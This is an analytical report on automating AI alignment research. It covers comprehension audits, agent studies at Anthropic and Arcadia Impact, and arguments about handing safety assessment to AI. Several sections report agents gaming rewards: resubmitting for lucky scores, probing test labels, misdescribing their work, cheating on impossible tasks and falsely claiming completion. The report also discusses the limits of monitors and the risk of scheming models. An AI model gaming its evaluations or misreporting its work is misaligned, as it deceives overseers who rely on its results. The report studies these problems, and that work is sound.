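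The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for closing a gap in a less critical area. A single critical gap results in a failure, and the laboratory must then pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, and the results must not affect anyone's performance review.

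Auditors cannot examine every contribution, so they would choose some at random. If a share f of all contributions would fail an audit, the chance that k random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits it takes to find a failure.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
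| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The table assumes that auditors always recognise poor understanding. If they recognised it only half the time, the chance would drop to 90%. Even if all 17 audits were passes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence.

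An invented case in the proposal shows what such an examination could reveal. A team has built a program that tests many model settings and automatically promotes the best one. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early. The team leader says the program excludes it. A colleague then opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Colleagues had reviewed every change and all the tests had passed, but the team fails the examination because nobody understood this part of the code.

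In a second invented case, an engineer saw a score on one benchmark jump by six points, reran the test with another seed on another machine, and reported the second result. The engineer cannot justify discarding the first run, but the team still passes the audit because the engineer knows what happened and can discuss the mistake. Bodkin and colleagues respond to errors of scientific judgement with advice, so that teams have no reason to hide them. A team could therefore pass with an experiment whose conclusion is wrong. Most of the flaws that led experts to reject the agents' papers in the shadow evaluations were errors of judgement.

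### How the examinations compare with nuclear licensing

Bodkin and colleagues cite the licensing of nuclear operators as a precedent. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses operators individually. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, which includes faults on a simulator. Once licensed, operators must keep passing tests to stay qualified.

A comprehension audit examines a team after it has finished a piece of work, and does not license anyone. Its subject is also less settled than a nuclear plant, which engineers designed according to well-understood principles. Examiners can prepare standard questions for nuclear operators, but an auditor has to learn each AI project first because the team's method may be only a month old.

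Nuclear licensing includes a simulator test, which checks whether operators can deal with a fault in addition to explaining the plant. Comprehension audits lack such a test, but auditors could add a similar one by giving the team an altered copy of its own experiment and asking it to find the flaw without AI. This would combine an oral examination with error injection, and a copy made for the meeting would pose little risk to real results.

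### Costs, evidence and objections

No laboratory has tried comprehension audits, and their designers describe the grading rules as immature. They propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, with no binding consequences. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. The main difficulty is therefore finding auditors who know as much as the researchers and are free to spend months on the task.

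The pilot could show whether two auditors give the same grades, with a target of 90% agreement. But Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if it found few gaps, it could not show whether staff understand their work or the audits fail to detect ignorance. An experiment by Shen and Tamkin gives some reason to think that tests can detect differences in understanding. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were worse at explaining concepts, reading code and debugging. They were learning something new, though, so the result is weak evidence about experienced researchers.

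Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make staff study their work more carefully. They cite research on pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, but formal accountability, the kind an audit imposes, had no significant effect on those pilots. The threat of a halted release may be a stronger incentive, but no study has tested it on researchers.

That threat also puts pressure on the auditors. A company may not want to be told to delay a release, and an outside auditor who depends on the company for income or access has a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that companies should not choose their own auditors, and that governments should eventually make audits compulsory. Without a common rule, a laboratory that fears falling behind could weaken its standard a little each year.

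Others might object that audits would blame individuals for work that no one could keep up with. The proposal tries to prevent this by holding the team responsible as a group and forbidding retaliation, but it does not give the team more time. At a company where agents write more in a week than staff could read, thorough auditors would often conclude that the team should produce less. The proposal's designers would probably accept this, since they want audits to slow development when people no longer understand it.

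The most basic objection is that human understanding may be unnecessary if AI reviewers catch more errors than people do. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own. But nobody has shown this for human review either, and it is unknown whether teams that can explain their work are better at finding its flaws. A laboratory that tried both planted errors and oral examinations could check by comparing each team's audit grade with the share of planted errors it found.

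## What automated alignment researchers have produced and how it was checked

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. An agent that proposes, runs and reports such research is called an automated alignment researcher (AAR). Agents already do some of this research, and the teams that run them have relied mainly on automated checks rather than planted errors or oral examinations.

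*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes experiments, conceptual work on what to aim for, and direct work on making a particular model behave better. It groups benchmark design with the conceptual work, although researchers usually design benchmarks alongside their experiments. In two studies at Anthropic, agents did experiments and direct work, and people decided how to measure success.

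### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave nine agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which imitates how people may one day have to train models more capable than themselves. A small language model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a larger model learns from the labels. The agents had to find a way to train the larger model to outperform the small one at judging which of two chat responses was better.

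Wen and colleagues measured success as the share of a performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. Recovering 23% of the gap would bring the student to 64.6%, and recovering 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% in five days and cost about $18,000. They worked for 800 hours in total, compared with 112 for two people working eight hours a day for a week. The agents could also invent new methods instead of only tuning existing ones.

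*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the best method also worked on other kinds of task, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Another method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. So the method that recovered 97% seems not to have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak. A single attempt can't show whether the agents' methods generally fail on such models.

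### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose behaviours with existing benchmarks partly to avoid tasks that people are bad at judging, which are the subject of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. The agents repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a small open model, and read the scores.

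For each benchmark, the team calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score was closed by the method. It then combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean is 40%. If it leaves any benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero.

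| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% |
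| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### The comparison with 28 researchers

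Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had published on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures for which people proposed ideas, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

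The people never saw a score, so they couldn't correct an idea that failed on one benchmark. This was a severe handicap because the overall score is a geometric mean, which falls to zero if an idea fails on any one benchmark. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability test and scored above zero. The agents' result, however, was the best of about 150 attempts per failure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards.

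On deception, the size of the agents' advantage depends heavily on which human result they are compared with. Anthropic reports that six human ideas closed an average of 20% of the gap, while the agents' best method closed an average of 85% over several runs. But that method did only 20% better than the best human idea. Both relied mainly on training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question.

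Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for dividing the work so that agents find promising methods and people refine them. Agents are cheap to run. Five of them working for 6.4 hours cost about $130 at the study's rate of $4 an hour per agent, not counting the computers that train the models, while eight hours of a participant's time cost $1,200.

The team also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. Both groups of agents began by reading the same published research, so this does not mean that human ideas are useless. In the April study, agents did much better when people gave each of them a different, deliberately vague starting point.

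### How the August study checked its agents

The August system applies several of the procedures that can replace an expert's intuition, and it can leave a method unscored if it breaks a rule. Before training, the agent writes a short paper describing its method, data and settings, with at least five references. The system freezes the paper before any results exist, so the agent can't change its explanation to fit them.

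One AI monitor reads the code to check that the method uses no benchmark data and doesn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Another compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ in any important way. This should catch the implementation drift that Trehan and Chopra saw. If the agent edits approved code, the new version needs its own approval. But the first monitor runs on the same model as the agents, so it may miss some of the same problems they do.

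A separate program then scores the trained model. The agents never see the test questions, and the operating system denies them access to the hidden benchmark. Because the scoring program tests the finished model, an accidental bug in an agent's training code cannot by itself inflate the score. The bug could make the paper's explanation wrong, but the model would still behave as measured. A fault in the scoring program would be more serious, since it could affect every method's score.

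The capability test is meant to reject methods that make a model safer but less useful. It consists of 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following tasks. A method fails only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on at least one of the three parts lies entirely below the original model's. With 200 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, each interval extends about six percentage points either side of the score, so a model could lose around 12 points and still pass.

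Instruction-following fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the methods had no effect and the results were independent, all ten would fall in only about one in 1,000 studies. The results are not fully independent because several of the ten share an original model, but the pattern still suggests that the methods reduce instruction-following. Chen and colleagues concede that the test "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". In the web version of the study, they write that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

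The hidden benchmark tests the same failure as the visible ones, but with different material. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. But a method can do well on a hidden benchmark and still fail on others. In a side experiment, agents saw scores from just one prompt-injection benchmark, and their best method closed 71% of the gap on it and 69% on the usual hidden benchmark. Of two other benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. Using several benchmarks during the search protected against such methods better than the hidden benchmark alone would have.

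Finally, the team audited the best methods with Petri. In this tool, one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and another scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. In three-turn conversations, the prompt-injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to a perfect 1. The deception score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The two scales measure different things and need not agree, but a reviewer who saw only the 82% would probably have expected the model to be more honest than it was in the audit.

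In another experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, their best data had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This test was more realistic than the work on small models. However, the agents were trying to improve their Petri score throughout, so Petri was no longer an independent check on the result.

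### Rule-breaking by the agents

After the main runs, an AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating. It flagged 39 (2.4%), which the team excluded. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in others, agents had broken the rules on training data or misdescribed what they were doing. None of the flagged methods was among the ten that the team reported.

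The 2.4% figure includes only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues do not estimate how much it missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's misbehaviour still tends to show in its written reasoning. The monitor checked for broken rules, so the figure does not measure how often agents made honest mistakes.

### What people still judged

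| Decision | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem to work on | People | People |
| How to measure success | People | People |
| Where to start | People suggested vague directions | Agents, in the main runs |
| What to try, and how to code it | Agents | Agents |
| Whether a method broke the rules | People disqualified invalid entries | AI monitors, using rules people wrote |
| Whether the tests were suitable | People | People |

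Anthropic understates people's work on the evaluation in the April study when it describes setting the direction as their only meaningful role. Wen and colleagues removed patterns from the data that would have given away the answers, but the agents still found unexpected shortcuts in the mathematics and coding tasks, so the team used only the chat task for the search. The researchers also had to understand the agents' methods, which they say took far less time than inventing them would have.

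In the August study, people inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. They checked that the labels were correct and that the benchmark provoked the intended behaviour. This check is useful, but the sample is small. If 11% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a sample of 25 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors.

A later version of the study has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The first version claimed that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because fallible people chose them.

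Some of these choices determined which methods won. In a week-long run on a larger model, the agents tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. The top method scored 48 points, but the system rejected it because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best acceptable method scored 21.6. In that run, 69 of the 73 rejected methods had the same fault. The check caught this because the researchers had foreseen that a model can look safer simply by refusing more often.

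People could also read the 1,601 papers the agents wrote. If each is about 1,000 words long, this would take 107 hours at 250 words a minute, or less than three weeks of full-time work. That is feasible for a research team, unlike reading every log. But readers would depend on the AI monitor's judgement that each paper matched its code.

### Runs that researchers misjudged

The AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact had more trouble working out what its agents had done. In 2026 its alignment team ran groups of four to six Claude agents, typically for about 16 hours. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions, and a shared leaderboard showed the agents their scores.

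In one run, the agents had to teach a model invented bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the rest of a bundle when shown only part of it. The score rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work. To look more closely, the team copied the agents' conversations from partway through the run and used the copies to ask the agents about their goals. Another model compared the answers and the agents' behaviour with what the researcher had wanted.

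This revealed that some agents had spent part of the run chasing the score. One had abandoned its own work to copy a rival, and another had made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping for a lucky result. The team didn't think this had spoiled the run as a whole, but the researcher had missed the behavior despite knowing the task well.

In another run, the agents had to collect evidence for an essay arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. AI judges scored the drafts and could give the same text different scores. After about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed, because the agents were mostly resubmitting it to get a higher score. The researchers told them to try something new, changed the scoring and supplied a human-written draft, but the agents soon went back to resubmitting.

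The team repeated the essay task without intervening, and the researcher dismissed the second run as worthless. On closer analysis, the run did contain some real work. One agent had started collecting and analysing forum posts after a restart, though it went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place. The team suspects that researchers who have formed an opinion of a run ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

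The logs became harder to check as runs went on, because the agents described their work in increasingly dense jargon that the researchers struggled to understand. The August study required agents to write a self-contained paper for every method, which may reduce this problem. Its agents also began each attempt in a fresh session, so they had less time to develop their own jargon.

These are case reports from one organisation, so they can't show how often researchers misjudge a run. The closer analysis could also be wrong, because an agent may give a misleading answer about its goals. One question hinted at the answer by asking whether the agent would behave differently without a competition. The essay task told agents which conclusion to support, and the team thinks this may have encouraged them to misbehave.

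Arcadia's leaderboard showed agents their scores on the hidden data, so an agent could keep submitting until it got a lucky score. In the August study, agents never saw their scores on the hidden benchmark, and the team also tested the final model in Petri. A researcher who misread the logs could still learn from these tests whether the final model behaved better. The essay had no comparable test, so somebody had to read it and judge the evidence.

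## Whether alignment research can be handed to AI if human review is weak

Plans to hand alignment research to AI depend on judgements that no test can settle, including whether the next model is safe enough to use. Arcadia's essay task also depends on judgements of this kind.

### The handover plan

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, describes and criticises the plan to hand alignment research to AI. Under this plan, developers first build agents that can do empirical alignment work, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. They confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of their own. The agents then gather evidence about whether their successor is safe. If the evidence is good enough, the developers deploy the successor, which helps to assess the next model.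 Once agents do every relevant task better than people, they take over main responsibility for the research.

The hope is that each model will be only slightly more capable than the last, so the earlier model will be able to do the research needed to make the next one safe. Each round ends with a safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming.

| Step | What agents do | What people must judge |
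|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Nothing yet | Whether the first agents are trustworthy |
| Experiments | Write code, run tests, report results | What to study and how to measure success |
| Interpretation | Summarise the findings | Whether a result from a test or a small model will hold for the next model |
| Safety assessment | Supply much of the evidence | How much all the evidence proves when taken together |
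| Deployment | Nothing | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Next round | Take on more of the interpretation and assessment | Whether people can check the new agents' research well enough to assess their successor |

Early in the plan, people make nearly all the judgements in the last column. Later, agents invent their own measures and lines of research and write more of the safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare people at that stage to a funding body that evaluates what its grants have produced.

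Mistakes can build up over the rounds. If each assessment independently had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one such mistake in ten rounds.

### Why errors could survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that handing alignment research to AI agents could fail even if every agent is honest, though deliberate sabotage would make it more dangerous. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a bus in a picture even if they can't say exactly how. The difficult ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

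Alignment research requires many judgement calls, according to Bowkis and colleagues. Developers can't test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty on test questions, and judge what the results imply about the model. Even work that seems clear-cut involves such judgements. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous conversation.

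The next premise is that training makes the remaining errors harder to find. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 45% overall. If training then eliminates each kind of error at the rate reviewers caught it, 10 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. Equally skilled reviewers would catch only about 23% of these.

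In this example, training on approval still helps, because the number of errors that get past reviewers falls from 55 to about 43. It would do harm if agents also learned to make wrong results more convincing, or if reviewers checked less carefully because they were finding so few errors.

Agents may also make mistakes that people don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test could infer the test's purpose. This mistake is easy to fix, but a human researcher would be unlikely to make it, so a reviewer might not check for it. Eventually, agents may propose solutions that rely on concepts people cannot follow, though Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas in the weak-to-strong study.

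Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that agents can produce misleading work. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, so the results are weak evidence of how often a reviewer without that knowledge would be fooled. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how many errors escape review.

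Even correct results can add up to a wrong assessment if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose developers start with a 50% probability that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report a finding that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the findings are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1% (odds of 1 to 2¹⁰). If all ten depend on one assumption about how models work, they may provide no more evidence than a single finding, which would leave the probability at 33%.

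Agents built on the same model are likely to share assumptions and blind spots, as AI reviewers do. Human reviewers also share biases. Developers could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, but they would then have to trust its choice.

The amount of research makes such connections harder to trace. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. The estimate assumes the agents write constantly at high speed, and Wen and colleagues used only nine. But even a much smaller gap would force people to rely on summaries.

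The last premise is that developers may have no safe way to learn from a wrong judgement about safety. Scientists often recover from mistaken judgements because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through a substance called the aether, and the idea was given up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may discover the mistake only when the model causes a catastrophe.

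Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. To learn whether an AI can make money, a company can let it trade with a virtual account, then with a small real one. The real account gives more direct feedback at greater risk, but the company can survive a failure. Griffin doubts that alignment has a similar series of tests leading up to superintelligence.

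The strength of this premise depends partly on how much models change between generations. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a wrong verdict might cause harm that people can contain and learn from. If a new model is much more capable, evidence from its predecessors may not apply, and the first serious mistake could be irreversible.

### What deskilling adds

Bowkis and colleagues' argument does not depend on deskilling, because they expect even practised experts to misjudge some fuzzy tasks. Deskilling would add failures on crisper tasks that a practised researcher could have judged correctly, such as finding a leaky data split or a bug in a scoring program.

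Losing the skill to review experiments would also weaken scalable oversight, one of the main remedies, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone. Many versions split a hard question into smaller ones for people to answer. For example, people might be asked whether a script tests what its description says, which is easy only for someone who can still read the script.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing which methods work on tasks that experts can judge but other people cannot, using the experts' verdict as the correct answer. If the experts lost the ability to judge those tasks, researchers would have no reliable answers to compare the methods' results with.

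The plan could also leave people to monitor automated work and take over when it goes wrong, which Bainbridge thought they do badly. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), suggests that people could evaluate automated research as it appears while "only actively intervening if they identify problems". This would avoid slowing down the agents, but people would be monitoring work they no longer practise. With each round, they would have to judge a more powerful model with less recent experience of experiments.

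How much skill reviewers lose depends on how long the handover takes. If it takes two years, most senior reviewers will have spent far longer writing experiments than supervising agents, and the mixed evidence from colonoscopy gives little reason to expect a large loss of knowledge. If it takes ten years, many reviewers may never have learned to write experiments themselves. Reviewers could become less attentive much sooner, since Lermen expects people to check less carefully after the first few rounds of results hold up.

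### Twelve separate flaws or one shared flaw

Suppose agents produce 200 results for a safety assessment, 20 of them flawed, and reviewers reject the flawed results they recognise and accept the rest. If reviewers recognise 39% of the flawed results, the rate at which people fixed silent defects in the coding experiment, they accept about 12 flawed results. If they recognise 90%, they accept two.

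| Detection rate | Flaws found | Flaws that survive | Share of accepted results with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 20 | 10% |
| 39% | 8 | 12 | 6% |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 4% |
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 1% |

The 39% detection rate comes from short Python tasks, and the rate for alignment research could be higher or lower. According to the table, four more flaws would survive if deskilling reduced reviewers' detection rate from 60% to 39%.

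Whether 12 missed flaws matter depends on where they are. If each affects one minor result, an assessment based on nearly 200 results might hardly change. But if one of the 20 flaws is in a scoring program that 60 results depend on, and the others affect one result each, reviewers who find 90% of the flaws but miss that one would leave 61 wrong results, while reviewers who find only 39%, including that one, would leave 12.

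More people have a chance to notice a shared flaw, but this helps little if they all trust the program and examine only the results, as happened with the DeepSpeed fault. Reviewers can therefore protect an assessment better by examining the benchmarks, scoring programs and assumptions that many results share than by dividing their time equally among the results.

### Automating the research that experiments can check

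Carlsmith shares many of these worries but thinks developers can reduce the danger by automating alignment research in the right order. He divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some research improves a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Some resembles ordinary science, where people can test ideas by experiment or check proofs. He calls the rest conceptual because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy.

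Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research resembles ordinary science and that people are good at evaluating this kind of work. For example, researchers found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating without removing it. Other people can repeat such an experiment and test competing explanations. They can also examine the model's internal workings and run new experiments at computer speed, advantages that neuroscientists lack. Carlsmith also thinks that companies have strong commercial reasons to get better at evaluating such work, because research on biology and on AI capabilities needs the same skill.

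Once agents can do this research reliably, developers could use them to improve the evaluation of everything else. Carlsmith suggests several experiments. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find ones they had missed. They could also train a model on easy problems and check its answers to harder ones, as evidence of how it will behave on problems too hard for anyone to check.

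Carlsmith's goal is an AI that safely does alignment research as well as, but not necessarily better than, the best human experts, whose work people already evaluate. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build one without major conceptual advances, much as they could build an AI physicist without doing much physics themselves. The alignment AI could then help with the conceptual work.

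This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that fuzzy tasks rule out automation from the start. Bowkis and colleagues propose some of the same experiments, including tests on finished research that an AI has not seen, but they are less confident that success would carry over. If a method helps physicists judge string theory, somebody still has to decide whether it will also help people judge the safety of a new model when they have no known answer to check against. Carlsmith concedes that assessing safety is partly conceptual work, and that a serious mistake in an assessment may leave no chance to correct it.

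The record of ordinary science is also less reassuring over short periods. The error in the brain-scan software went uncorrected for 15 years, and the mirror-image protein structure for five. Developers could release several generations of AI models in that time. Agents can run the decisive experiment much faster than people can, but a person or an agent has to think of it first.

### Letting benchmarks decide

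In a direct reply to Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues accept that flawed human judgement can let an automated researcher's errors through. But they argue that this danger is smaller when benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a method works. In their study, a persuasive write-up could not raise a method's score, so agents had less to gain from errors that look convincing to people.

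Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from proposing and running experiments to designing good evaluations. They also think automation could extend to work that is harder to evaluate if agents found a general way for a weak supervisor to train a stronger model, since developers could use it where people are the weak supervisors. Anthropic gives the example of training Claude to plan research projects, which is much harder to score than a chat benchmark.

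But the agents in that study exploited weaknesses in the evaluation that nobody on the team had predicted. In mathematics, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, they worked out which models' solutions were more often right. They also discovered some correct test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The agents continued to find new weaknesses as the team repaired the ones it knew about.

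A harder test set did not expose all of these tricks. The researchers had prepared mathematics and coding problems that differed from the training problems, but methods that exploited patterns in the data worked on both. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. Someone still has to choose those datasets and recognise when they share a weakness with the old ones.

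The August study needed similar judgements. Chen and colleagues treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so the hidden benchmark for deception did not have to cover lying on instruction. That choice is reasonable, but it affects what a good score on "deception" means. Their Petri audits used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to question the models and to judge the answers, so a blind spot in that model could affect both steps.

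Benchmarks also cannot measure failures that nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new, and that some failures may appear only when a model works for days. One of their suggestions is software that would automatically turn a few examples of a new failure into a benchmark. This would make tests available sooner, but AI would then do part of the job that people did in their study. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI-made measures may contain flaws that people find hard to spot, and that these flaws would spread to all later research that optimises for those measures.

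For failures that researchers already understand and can measure, benchmarks replace thousands of human judgements with a few. But handing alignment research to AI also depends on judging whether a model that passes the benchmarks will be safe in use, and benchmarks don't provide that judgement.

### The argument behind an experiment

*Automation collapse* (2024), by Irving and colleagues, explains why experiments cannot supply that judgement by themselves. It compares ways of using AI to develop a training method meant to produce safe models. In one, people design the method and AI fills in the details. In another, AI designs the method and people judge it only by experiments on the models it produces.

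If an agent invents a training method and the resulting model behaves well in every test, that is evidence of safety only if the tests would have caught an unsafe model. To show that they would have, people need an argument about the whole setup, including what the agent could do, how it produced the model and what the tests might miss. They would need the same kind of argument for a method they had designed themselves. Irving and colleagues say the AI-designed method "collapses" into a human-designed one, because its safety still depends on human reasoning.

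They don't think this makes automation useless, since agents may still find good methods much faster. But they say people must write down the safety argument before the agents start, and examine it as closely as they would the argument for any other method. If the argument holds, it may also show how to get the same benefit with less automation. A simpler arrangement would be easier to analyse and might work with weaker models.

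Reviewers can read the AI's method and its explanation of why the method is safe, rather than relying on test results alone. This gives them more work, because they would have to judge new algorithms, new kinds of experiment and the AI's own reasoning about both. For example, if an agent found a prompt that makes a model misbehave, a reviewer would have to decide whether the prompt reveals a real danger or a case so contrived that it would almost never occur.

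This argument is a good answer to the claim that an objective benchmark removes the fallible judge, but benchmarks could still save a lot of work. Irving and colleagues would require people to justify the evaluation before relying on it. After that, people can apply it to thousands of methods. Having a few experts spend months on one justification is more realistic than having them examine every method.

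### Who validates the tests

The proposals differ in how often people have to judge, and in what they need to know.

| Proposal | Who chooses and validates the tests | Where hands-on experience matters |
|---|---|---|
| Automate checkable research first | People, later with AI help that earlier experiments have tested | Judging the early results and providing correct answers for those experiments |
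| Let benchmarks decide | People, for each benchmark | Checking labels, recognising the intended behaviour and noticing shortcuts |
| Write a safety argument for the whole arrangement | People, before the agents start | Knowing how similar tests have failed |
| Check each AI-designed method directly | People, for every method they rely on | Following the code, the experiments and the reasoning |

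Some of this work requires subject knowledge more than experience of running experiments. For example, a person checking a benchmark's labels has to know the right answers. Other parts are harder without practice. When Chen and colleagues inspected a benchmark, they had to decide whether a model was showing the intended bad behaviour or had misunderstood the test. Someone who has seen many examples of both should find it easier to tell the difference, although the study didn't test this.

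Wen and colleagues did not predict the agents' tricks, although two of them had worked on the same problem by hand. That experience may have helped them recognise the tricks afterwards, but they do not compare themselves with less experienced reviewers. Researchers who validate benchmarks probably need practice at both running experiments and studying how agents exploit tests. A laboratory would need relatively few such people, so it could give them time for both.
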